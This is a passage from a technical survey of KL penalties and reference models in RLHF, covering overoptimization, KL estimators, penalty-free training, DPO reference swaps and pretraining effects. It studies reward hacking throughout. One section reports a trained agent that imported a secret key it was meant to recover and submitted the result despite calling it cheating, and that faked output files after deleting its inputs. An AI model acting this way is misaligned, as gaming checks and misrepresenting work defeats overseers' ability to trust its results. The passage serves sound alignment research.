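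Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then usefulness grows without bound as β approaches zero. But the gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors and usefulness are not independent, so that responses with large errors in their favor also tend to be bad. If so, heavy optimization selects for poor responses, as the weak-optimization explanation supposes, rather than just wasting effort on overrated ones.

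### Later sweeps

Later work has not consistently supported the comparison with early stopping. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models to follow general instructions and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. With a tuned KL penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the reference responses 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent without a penalty. The 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8 percent of the time with the penalty and 44.2 percent without it. These gaps are larger than one would expect if the penalty were only a form of early stopping, although tuning its strength gave the penalized runs more chances to do well.

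They also tested the claim that resetting the reference is equivalent to lowering β. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a summarization task, resets raised the win rate from 62 to 78 percent, and no value of β matched the results with resets. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resets made almost no difference.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the effects of reward error and distance from the initial model. Its method penalizes only tokens that a model of the reward model's training data would not produce. In a sweep of ordinary KL penalties, the gold score rose steadily only near the initial model, while the new method kept improving it at larger KLs. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 76 percent of comparisons when responses contained only unpenalized tokens,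 and on 58 percent otherwise. This suggests that the damage came from producing responses the reward model scored inaccurately, and that distance from the initial model was only a rough measure of this. The method still constrains the policy, but to text like the preference data rather than to the initial model.

Neither a good β nor a safe KL carries over reliably from one model to another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) settled on β values from 0.005 to 0.1 for four small models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained without a reference penalty, and its Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at KLs similar to those at which the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion did not immediately collapse. The agreement between two policy sizes in the 2022 experiments may therefore not generalize.

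Wang and colleagues call the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far a policy can follow a bad reward without correcting the reward. It can also prevent useful changes. In one *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) experiment, training without a penalty made reward hacking rarer. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 98 to 82 percent. The penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of good and bad answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach. Prior-anchoring assumes this is true, and a sweep from a single reference model can't show how often it is.

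### The same β can mean different penalties

All of this assumes that β multiplies the KL divergence in the objective. In much real training code, β multiplies an estimate of the KL computed from sampled tokens. Let q be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The K1 estimator is −log q, and K3 is q − 1 − log q. Both give the right KL on average, and K3 is less noisy.

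Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as in the classic PPO recipe, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly, as in the widely used GRPO. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that, of the four combinations of estimator and placement, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient when the policy trains on its own fresh samples.

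Putting K1 in the loss has no effect on the average gradient. K1's gradient is the gradient of the policy's log-probability, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples because probabilities sum to 1. Changing β therefore changes only the amount of noise. When Shah and colleagues trained models on math problems this way, the stable Qwen runs did about as well as training with no penalty, and most of the Llama runs became unstable.

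GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, which trains stably, but the average gradient is that of a token-level forward KL rather than the standard penalty. Forward KL mainly penalizes the policy for giving too little probability to responses that the reference often gives, so it does little to discourage an exploit that the reference rarely produces.

The three-response example with reference model A shows how much this can matter. If each response is a single token, setting the gradient to zero gives

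π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 1, the exploit's share is 35 percent, compared with 0.5 percent under the usual penalty. At β = 0.2, it is 87 percent instead of 33. The prior, the reward and the coefficient are the same in each comparison. A real run would still have to sample the exploit often enough to learn it.

Shah and colleagues could not have observed this problem, because their reward came from a program that checked answers, not from a learned reward model. They found that K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6 percent on math and 19 percent on science questions outside the training domain. Both methods did better with smaller β, as one would expect when the reward is accurate and the penalty mainly limits how much the model improves.

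The reported KL can be wrong as well. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) explains that K2, which is half the square of log q, gives the correct gradient in the loss but the wrong value for the KL, so a team could plot the wrong KL even while applying the right penalty. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared all three estimators in the loss, for models that generate text by gradually refining it, and found that only K2 trained stably. With K1, the policy drifted freely while its estimated KL fell below zero, which is impossible for a real KL divergence.

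## Training with no KL penalty at all

Several developers now train with β set to zero. This avoids the estimation problem because it removes the KL term, and with it the reference model, from the objective. It doesn't necessarily remove the influence of the prior, because training still begins from an initial model, and the policy can stay close to that model for reasons unrelated to β. Good behavior after such training is therefore weaker evidence against prior-anchoring than it would be if the KL penalty were the only thing holding the policy near its pretrained behavior.

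### Recipes without a penalty

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, trained Qwen models, with β set to zero, to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. A program checked each result. After at most 500 updates, their 9-billion-parameter model scored 57.2 percent on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark, up from 41.9. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered reward overall, though they give no figures for this.

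In these collapses the training reward itself fell, often after about 300 updates, whereas in overoptimization the proxy reward keeps rising. Ivison and colleagues attribute the collapses partly to small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that computes updates. The problem was worse on long tasks, growing after 10 turns of interaction and never appearing in pilot runs with fewer than five. The penalty seems to have helped TMax by stabilizing training, which provides little evidence about whether it also protects good behavior from a flawed reward.

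According to *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, working with Tsinghua University, dropped the KL term from the model's reinforcement learning on math, science and code to speed up improvement. The β = 2 in the paper's equations limits a numerical mismatch like the one in TMax and is not a KL coefficient. Judge models and automatic checks marked each answer right or wrong. A later stage trained general conversation, partly with learned reward models, and Zhipu doesn't say whether that stage used a KL penalty.

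GLM-5's last stage then moved the model back toward earlier versions of itself, to recover skills that successive stages had eroded. It scored each token by

log( π_teacher / π )

where the teacher is a checkpoint from an earlier stage. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this score is minus the KL divergence from the teacher. Zhipu therefore removed the KL penalty from one stage and ended with another stage that does nothing except reduce a KL divergence.

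Lambert reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used no KL penalty and no reference policy in its recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (*Kimi K3*, 2026). For Kimi K2, it is probably safer to say that there was no fixed reference, because *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes that model's objective as a series of rounds, each defined relative to the policy from the previous round.

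A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes much more than how far it can end up from the original model. As with the reference resets described earlier, optimization pressure adds up across rounds, so 20 fully optimized rounds with a KL coefficient of 1 are equivalent to a single round at β = 0.05. The policy can move arbitrarily far if the developer runs enough rounds.

### Why the policy stays close anyway

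Training starts at the initial model's weights, so any distance between the policy and the initial model has to come from the updates. Each update moves the weights only a little. TMax, for example, used a learning rate of one millionth.

Those updates depend on what the policy already does. At each step, TMax sampled 32 responses to each of eight prompts and compared each response's reward with the average for its prompt. Responses above the average became more likely and those below it less likely. If all 32 responses to a prompt failed, there was nothing to learn from them, and the software discarded the group. A response the initial model gives once in a thousand attempts would appear in about 3 percent of groups of 32.

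Over 500 updates, this comes to 128,000 responses, so a habit that occurs once in ten million responses would have only about a 1 percent chance of appearing. As in the earlier comparison of reference models A and B, sampling protects the policy from very rare exploits, but longer training gives it more chances to find them. Training can also make these exploits more likely if it reinforces responses that resemble them.

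Sampling gives much less protection once an exploit has appeared and scored well. GLM-5 used the standard GRPO calculation, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, a single success among 32 responses gets an advantage of about 5.6. If half the responses succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1. The larger advantage for rare successes helps a model learn from a rare correct solution, but it reinforces a rare successful cheat just as strongly.

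Clipping also slows changes to the policy. The algorithm compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under the policy that generated it. In GLM-5's reasoning stage, a token that training favors stops contributing to the update once it has become 1.28 times as likely. TMax used a related method that ignores tokens whose probabilities under the two policies differ too much.

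These limits apply afresh to every batch, so clipping only weakly limits drift from the initial model over a long run. A token that became 1.28 times as likely at each update would go from a probability of 0.1 percent to more than 10 percent in 19 updates. Lambert writes that developers of agents now worry more about drift from the policy that produced the samples than about drift from the initial model, and clipping addresses the first kind.

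Policies trained without a KL penalty often don't move very far from the initial model. Lambert shows a run that applied GRPO with β = 0 to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo base model, with no SFT. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed, while KL from the initial model rose and then fluctuated without growing steadily.

### What training preserves without a penalty

The best evidence that a model stays close to its starting point at β = 0 comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), who compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the same prompts in *RL's Razor*. They trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, separately on math, science questions and tool use. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They then measured how much of its earlier ability the model had kept, using unrelated benchmarks of knowledge,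 common sense, coding and instruction-following.

A method may cause little forgetting simply because it hasn't taught the model much. To control for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared reinforcement learning with SFT at equal performance on the new task. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar performance only with substantial forgetting, and in math even small gains came with considerable forgetting.

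They found that KL divergence from the initial model, measured on the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting. The much-quoted R² of 0.96, which means that KL accounted for 96 percent of the variation, comes from a toy problem. A small network learned to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the researchers tested whether it still recognized items of clothing. For the language models, R² was 0.71, a respectable fit that leaves 29 percent of the variation unexplained. They computed KL by averaging over the initial model's outputs, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's. In the toy problem, KL in the usual direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

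The toy problem allowed a more direct test of what causes forgetting. Any even digit was a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different policies scored perfectly. Shenfeld and colleagues found the one closest to the initial network and trained toward it with SFT, which caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The usual problem with SFT is evidently that its examples come from another source and can move the model far from where it started, not that the method itself is harmful.

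One experiment compared four training methods on the science questions to find out what keeps reinforcement learning close to the starting model. Two methods learned from the model's own samples and two from fixed examples, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own samples reached the same accuracy as the other two with much less KL, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

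TMax shows a similar pattern at a larger scale. Ivison and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model only on terminal tasks, but it also improved from 44.0 to 53.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and from 73.3 to 91.1 percent on competition math. If the lack of a penalty had let the model drift badly, at least some of these scores would probably have fallen.

These results support half of the prior-anchoring explanation, that the policy stays close to where it started. The experiments didn't test the other half, that staying close makes the policy behave well, because they measured skills rather than honesty or restraint. The reward in *RL's Razor* was also meant to be accurate, so its experiments couldn't show whether staying close protects a model from a bad reward.

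Pretraining can also affect how a model changes after alignment training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained aligned models further and found that they tended to revert toward their pretrained behavior, a tendency the researchers call elasticity. The effects of alignment faded quickly at first, then much more slowly as a model neared its pretrained distribution. Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The researchers suggest that because pretraining uses vastly more data than alignment, a little further training disturbs the alignment much more than it disturbs the pretrained behavior.

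No setting of β would reveal this pull. But elasticity describes how easily later training undoes alignment, and the prior-anchoring explanation needs something slightly different, which is whatever stops a flawed reward from spoiling the model in the first place.

### A few tokens can change the plan

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared trained models' next-token probabilities with those of their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at every position in the trained models' responses to competition math problems. One model was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with looser clipping and no KL penalty, and its probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83 percent of positions. For a second model, trained with a more restrictive recipe, they were almost unchanged at over 98 percent. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

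Where the probabilities changed, training mostly shifted weight among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. The changes were largest on average near the start of a response, where a model often chooses its approach. DAPO could also overturn choices the base model had been confident about.

This is weaker support for anchoring than it looks, because those few positions matter so much. The team let the base model write solutions but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. Accuracy rose toward the trained model's level as the number of replacements grew. Replacing a similarly small number of tokens in the trained model's solutions with the base model's choices lowered accuracy to the base model's level. Almost all of the text could have come from either model, but the few remaining tokens determined whether the answer was right.

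The same would apply if training taught a model to cheat. This is the earlier objection that staying close to the initial model's token probabilities keeps text natural but doesn't restrain plans. If a single token in a 1,000-token response determines whether the model cheats, the 4.6 nats calculated earlier average less than 0.005 nats per token. The model would write the other 999 tokens exactly as the initial model would have after deciding to cheat, probably in fluent and reasonable prose.

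Ivison and colleagues found two clear examples in a light check of their trained 9-billion-parameter model. In a code-breaking task, the agent imported the secret key it was supposed to recover. It wrote that this was cheating and needed fixing, but submitted the solution anyway, reasoning that the task "doesn't prohibit accessing other modules or the key array". In another task, the agent accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process. It made placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand.

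Both attempts scored zero. These cases show that a model can explain a bad plan in ordinary language, so a measure of how natural its text is would not catch the plan. They don't show that training without a penalty causes cheating, because the researchers report no matching check of the model before training and leave open whether their recipe contributed.

### Right-or-wrong rewards are a special case

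The confirmed examples of training without a KL penalty mostly use rewards that mark an answer right or wrong. With these rewards, the prior can keep its influence even at β = 0, for a reason that doesn't apply to most reward models.

If several responses tie for the highest score, the best policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model, even as β approaches zero. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a related result for training with no penalty. With a right-or-wrong reward, and under some simplifying assumptions, policy gradient training converges on the policy closest to the initial model among those that always succeed, though real training only approximates this.

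In the earlier example, reference model B gives the exploit a hundred times less often than reference model A. Suppose a program checks the answers and accepts both the helpful response and, wrongly, the exploit. For both models, the table compares this program with the original reward model, which scores the exploit highest.

| Reward | Initial model | Exploit in the limit | KL from initial model (nats) |
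|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | A | 0.33% | 1.2 |
| Right or wrong | B | 0.003% | 1.2 |
| Reward model | A | 100% | 6.9 |
| Reward model | B | 100% | 11.5 |

When β is zero and the reward comes from the checker, the prior still determines how the policy chooses among passing answers, so B remains a hundred times safer than A however long training continues. With the reward model, enough training eliminates both the prior's effect on the final policy and B's advantage, provided that the run samples the exploit at some point.

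This protection depends on honest success being common. Suppose a task is so difficult that the initial model solves it honestly 1 percent of the time and fools the checker 5 percent of the time. The policy closest to the initial model that always passes would cheat in five out of six responses. This could partly explain why Greenblatt saw more cheating on very difficult tasks, although he observed finished models and could not test this.

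Programs that check answers can be badly flawed too. Ivison and colleagues later asked a language model to audit the 14,601 tasks they had first generated for TMax. It judged that 76 percent had checks weak enough to pass incomplete work, and that another 11 percent contained leaked answers. Agents trained on these tasks had nevertheless improved on separate benchmarks, so training must have reinforced a good deal of real work. The initial model may have rarely tried to exploit the gaps, which would fit prior-anchoring, or 500 updates may have been too few to teach it to, which would fit weak optimization.

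Human feedback is a harder test of training without a KL penalty. A learned reward model gives graded scores and rarely produces exact ties, so small errors can decide which response wins. *GLM-5* describes reward models that output a single score as more prone to reward hacking than fixed rules, and Lambert considers checkable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The main runs in the 2022 OpenAI experiments had no KL penalty, and their gold scores peaked and then fell.

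Developers therefore can't infer from the success of penalty-free training on math and code whether they could safely remove the penalty from RLHF. That success also doesn't show that optimization works without a good prior, since every model here began with one. Testing that requires a different starting point, as in the β = 0 experiments on models that researchers pretrained from scratch.

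## Changing the reference model while keeping the initial model

A developer can keep the KL penalty but compute it against a different model. Training starts from the initial model's weights, while the reference model provides only the probabilities used in the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that the reference is often, but not necessarily, the model before fine-tuning. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), developers in practice use the SFT model as both the initial and the reference model.

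When the reference model and the initial model are the same, a policy could behave well because of where it started or because of what the penalty pulls it toward. Training the same initial model with different reference models can separate these effects. Only the reference model appears in the formula for the best policy, so in theory the initial model shouldn't matter if training reaches that policy, but real training usually stops well before then.

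### How DPO uses its reference

Most experiments of this kind use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without using a separate reward model or sampling from the policy. Its derivation uses the earlier expression for the reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

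Let m be the policy's margin on a pair, meaning the logarithm of how many times likelier it is to give the preferred response than the rejected one. Let m_ref be the reference's margin. The loss for that pair is

−log σ( β · (m − m_ref) )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls when the policy favors the better response more strongly than the reference does, even if the policy still gives the worse response more often.

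Each pair affects an update in proportion to σ(−β(m − m_ref)), so the reference determines each pair's weight, as Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-DPO*. If the policy starts as a copy of its reference, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With a different reference, pairs already have different weights at the first step.

A pair's weight falls to 12 percent once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by 2/β nats, which is 200 nats at β = 0.01 but only 2 nats at β = 1. With a large β, training therefore raises the policy's margin to about the reference's and little further.

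### Two models and three references

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Yixin Liu, Pengfei Liu and Arman Cohan trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, mistral-7b (built on Mistral 7B) and tulu-2-7b (built on Llama 2). They used UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 pairs of chatbot responses that GPT-4 had scored. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares its own answers to about 800 instructions with the model's. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted for length.

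Before DPO, mistral-7b scored 7.57 on the benchmark and tulu-2-7b scored 8.50. Each model first served as its own reference. Two stronger chat models then replaced it as the reference: mistral-v0.2, which scores 20.55, and llama3, a 70-billion-parameter model that scores 34.40.

| β | mistral-7b, own reference | mistral-7b, mistral-v0.2 | mistral-7b, llama3 | tulu-2-7b, own reference | tulu-2-7b, mistral-v0.2 | tulu-2-7b, llama3 |
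|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 18.74 | 13.29 | – | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | – | 20.25 | 9.59 | – | 7.85 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | – | – | 9.96 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | – | – | 10.46 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 17.18 | 15.37 | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.29 |

With its own reference, mistral-7b peaked at 16.25 with β = 0.01, while tulu-2-7b peaked at 10.46 with β = 0.02 and broke down completely at 0.005. Both models did best with a much weaker penalty than the β = 0.1 used in earlier recipes, but they got worse at β values not far below the best one.

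At β = 0.1, mistral-7b scored 14.03 with itself as the reference model, 19.58 with mistral-v0.2 and 10.99 with llama3. All three runs used the same initial model, preference data and β, so the same β can have different effects depending on the reference model.

The best β for mistral-7b also rose from 0.01 to 1 when mistral-v0.2 became the reference. The form of the loss may explain this. A model that is its own reference does not improve by matching it, so it needs a small β to improve much, whereas matching a stronger model is already an improvement. At β = 10, training on the preference labels raises the policy's margins only a fraction of a nat above the reference's, yet mistral-7b still scored 18.74, higher than in any run with its own reference.

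Most of the gain therefore probably came from information in the reference about which answers are good. Such information has the same formal effect as a better reward. The best run scored 20.25, no higher than mistral-v0.2, so a team that already had that model would have gained little on this benchmark by using it as a reference.

With mistral-v0.2 as its reference, tulu-2-7b never got back to its score before training, and it degenerated whenever β was 0.1 or less. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a reference has to be similar to the model being trained. They say that mistral-7b and mistral-v0.2 share a base model, and that tulu-2-7b and llama3 both come from the Llama family. Their guess is reasonable, but it rests on four combinations of models. Tulu-2-7b also gained only 0.71 points with llama3 as its reference, which is no larger than the standard deviations of about 0.8 points that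 Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) report on the same benchmark in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*.

The researchers also tried weaker references for mistral-7b. Dropping the reference, which treats every response as equally likely beforehand, gave a best score of 12.84 and answers twice as long as ordinary DPO's. Using the SFT model's probability for the response, not conditioned on the prompt, gave 13.63. These runs started from the same weights as the ordinary DPO run that scored 16.25, so some of DPO's benefit came from the reference and not just from a good starting point. This supports prior-anchoring.

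These results don't show that good pretraining was responsible. The strong references had already been post-trained as assistants, so their advantage may have come from SFT or preference training. DPO trained the policy on a fixed set of responses, so the policy could not sample an exploit and be rewarded for it. GPT-4 both scored the training data and judged the results. The benchmark measured helpfulness and had little to do with dishonesty or cheating.

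The experiment also did not test for overoptimization, although one result looks a bit like it. When β fell from 0.01 to 0.005 with mistral-7b as its own reference, the share of validation pairs in which the model ranked the preferred response above the rejected one rose from 61 to 70 percent, but its benchmark score fell by nearly 4 points. Unstable training could explain this equally well, since tulu-2-7b broke down at the same β.

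### A reference trained on the same preferences

A developer without access to a stronger model can train a reference model on the preference data. Pan and colleagues first trained an SFT model with DPO or a similar method. They then restarted from the original SFT model and trained it on the same data, using the first trained model as the reference. Across Llama and Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this raised scores by an average of 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions.

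In theory this shouldn't help, because two fully optimized runs are equivalent to a single run with a smaller β, as with the reference resets described earlier. Pan and colleagues tuned β for every method, so the gain probably comes from how the new reference weights the pairs during incomplete training. Liu, Liu and Cohan had tried nearly the same method with mistral-7b and gained only half a point, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

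The reference can also be wrong about particular pairs. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1 in which the reference favors the rejected response by 3 nats and the policy favors it by 1. The policy still ranks the pair incorrectly, but the pair's weight has dropped to 12 percent because the policy is 2 nats better than the reference.

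This situation is common. Even a preference-trained reference gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45 percent of UltraFeedback pairs. Some of these cases may only reflect length, since longer responses have lower total probabilities. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, setting m_ref to zero whenever it is negative, improved on DPO's scores by an average of 41 percent.

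Their remedy depends on the preference labels being right. Suppose annotators mistakenly prefer a flawed answer that the reference almost never gives. Ordinary DPO would stop pushing once the policy favored that answer somewhat more than the reference did. With the reference's margin set to zero, training would keep pushing until the policy favored the flawed answer over the better one. So the change removes the reference's influence exactly where, on the prior-anchoring account, it should protect against a bad reward.

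### Reinforcement learning toward another model

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, ran the same kind of experiment with reinforcement learning. They trained two SFT models from the same base model on the same data, with different random seeds. They started PPO from one of them but penalized distance from a third model, made by averaging the two models' weights. They tested the method on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

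The averaged reference helped modestly. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 preferred the resulting models to ordinary PPO models about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Most comparisons were ties; Mistral, for example, had 109 wins, 65 losses and 326 ties. Before any reinforcement learning, the averaged model also earned a higher proxy reward than either SFT model, so the better reference again contained some extra information about good answers.

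Chegini and colleagues also ran a control in which PPO started from one SFT model and the penalty pulled it toward the other. This run won only 43 percent of the time against ordinary PPO, even after they tuned the penalty. They think the policy ended up in a region of lower reward near the other model. But the two SFT models differed only in their random seeds, so it's hard to see why one region should be much worse than the other. Perhaps the policy used much of its training moving between two equally good models. If so, a poor result after swapping references doesn't necessarily mean the new reference is a worse prior.

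Ordinary PPO worked best with β = 0.2. With β = 0.01, the best value for the averaged reference, ordinary PPO produced gibberish, though the evidence for this is a single sample response. Still, a coefficient that is safe with one reference may be unsafe with another, even when the initial model is the same.

Separating the two models also created a new way to exploit the penalty. KL starts at zero when the initial model is the reference, but above zero when the reference is a different model. The policy can then reduce KL by writing less, since an empty response adds none. At high β, response length tended toward zero.

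Penalizing distance from each of the two SFT models separately, with equal weight, did no better than ordinary PPO. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that this is equivalent to the single penalty toward a geometric mean described earlier, which is different from averaging the models' weights. The geometric mean gives a response low probability if any reference produces it very rarely. Using several references could therefore protect against an exploit that only some of them produce often, but Chegini and colleagues' two models were too similar to test this.

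### References that move during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues updated DPO's reference model during training, either by blending the current policy's weights into it at every step or by replacing it with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way scored more than 27 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.2 for ordinary DPO. The ordinary DPO score came from another team's run, so the comparison is less reliable than it looks.

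Another of their experiments bears more directly on overoptimization. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at several values of β and asked GPT-4 to rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the original SFT model, fixed and moving references did about equally well. Farther away, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference, and the moving reference gave better answers at the same KL from the original model. The loss of quality therefore depends on how the policy moves away from the original model as well as how far, whereas a simple version of prior-anchoring would attribute it to distance alone.

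It is unclear how general this is. Ackermann and colleagues found that moving references changed DPO's win rate on a summarization task by only −1.4 to +1.8 percentage points. With GRPO and a learned reward model, resets raised the win rate from 54 to 70 percent for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, consistent with their large gain for Pythia. But on general instructions, resets were no better than a fixed reference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and worse for the 3-billion-parameter one.

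Developers of reasoning models reset the reference for a more practical reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can dominate the loss, so the policy almost stops changing. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy lets learning continue.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* explains mathematically why a fixed reference can hold training back. In a constructed example, the base model gives the highest-scoring response at least one time in six. Simple reinforcement learning raises the average reward but makes this best response exponentially rare for a time, because probability shifts to other fairly good responses, and training stalls. A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, since a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward is also too weak to keep the best response common. Resetting the reference frequently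 allows a strong penalty in each round, which keeps the best response common enough to learn from.

The proof defines the best response as the one with the highest reward, which is good only if the reward is accurate. If that response is an exploit, a stall delays the exploitation, and resetting the reference model removes that accidental protection. In the ideal case, the paper's bound on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of how rare the best response is. Making an exploit a hundred times rarer, as reference model B did earlier compared with A, would raise that bound by only about two-thirds. Finding the exploit by sampling could still take a hundred times as many responses. With a moving reference, the better prior would therefore protect against exploitation mainly by making the exploit hard to find.

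## The same reinforcement learning on different pretraining mixtures

Swapping the reference model doesn't change the initial model's pretraining. To learn how much pretraining matters, researchers have to pretrain several models on different data and then train them all with the same reinforcement learning. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, did this with models small enough to pretrain from scratch. They also varied the KL coefficient, β, so readers can compare its effect with that of the pretraining data.

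### Formats that reveal their source

The researchers pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents and code, plus varying amounts of three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as Python functions that all have the same name. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions that also use code, but enclose it in special tags. OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions in ordinary prose. A simple text search could therefore show which dataset a model's answer resembled.

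They then trained each model with PPO, without SFT first, on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The default β was 0.001.

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets at first answered in a mixture of formats. Within the first pass over the training questions, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM-style code, and most of its gain in accuracy came during the switch. Other small models also settled on one format, usually the one in which they had been most accurate after pretraining.

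This is more drastic than the earlier result on right-or-wrong rewards would suggest, because the always-successful policy closest to the initial model would keep every format that can produce a correct answer. Suppose a model writes 62 percent of its answers in one format, with 10 percent accuracy, and 28 percent in another, with 20 percent accuracy. If training kept only the correct answers in their original proportions, the two formats would end up almost equally common. But a small model can easily learn to prefer one format on every question, even though it can't learn to answer them all correctly, and training keeps favoring a format as long as it stays more accurate.

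### Changing the coefficient

Removing the KL penalty (β = 0) gave much the same results as β = 0.001. With β = 0.01, the model pretrained on all three datasets still answered mostly in TinyGSM's format but kept some prose answers, and its final accuracy was similar. The higher coefficient also preserved some variety, as the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts held steady, whereas with β = 0.001 it fell slightly by the end of training.

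A rough calculation shows why these penalties had so little effect. If a model uses a format 28 percent of the time, switching to it completely, with no other change, costs ln(1/0.28), or about 1.3 nats. At β = 0.01 this reduces the objective by 0.013, so a gain of 1.3 percentage points in accuracy would pay for it. At β = 0.001 a gain of 0.13 points would be enough. (This ignores PPO's rescaling of rewards.)

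The algorithm mattered too. With GRPO, the model converged on TinyGSM's format even at β = 0.01. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because their GRPO code put the penalty in the loss and their PPO code put it in the reward, a difference discussed earlier.

They also tried expert iteration, in which a model generates answers and the researchers fine-tune the original base model on the correct ones, then repeat. After three rounds, the small models had shifted only mildly toward one format. Restarting from the base model each time seems to have preserved its mixture of formats but lowered accuracy. A model pretrained on eight passes of TinyGSM stayed below 45 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent after PPO.

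### Changing the data

Changing the pretraining data had a much larger effect than changing β. One small model was pretrained on one pass through TinyGSM and four through OpenMathInstruct1. Before PPO, 62 percent of its answers were in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28 percent in TinyGSM's, and PPO quickly shifted them to TinyGSM's. Another model was pretrained on eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1. Its starting proportions were similar, and it was again more accurate in TinyGSM's format, but PPO shifted its answers almost entirely to OpenMathInstruct1's. Its accuracy dropped during the switch, declined further near the end of training and finished below the first model's.

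The KL penalty can't explain which format the second model converged on. With those starting proportions, converging on OpenMathInstruct1's format gives a KL divergence about 0.8 nats lower than converging on TinyGSM's. At β = 0.001, that difference is equivalent to less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Pretraining must have influenced the outcome almost entirely through the initial model's weights, as in the penalty-free recipes described earlier.

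This doesn't look like overoptimization either, because the model was rewarded for correct answers and became worse at giving them. Zhao and colleagues call it a failure mode of reinforcement learning but don't identify the cause.

The result suggests that a prior includes more than the response probabilities in the formula for the best policy. An idealized algorithm that adjusted each response separately would have favored TinyGSM's format from the first step in both models, because that format was more accurate. But in a neural network, reinforcing one response changes the probabilities of many others, and pretraining determines which ones. Four extra passes over OpenMathInstruct1 seem to have changed how the model learned from rewards while barely changing its initial mix of formats.

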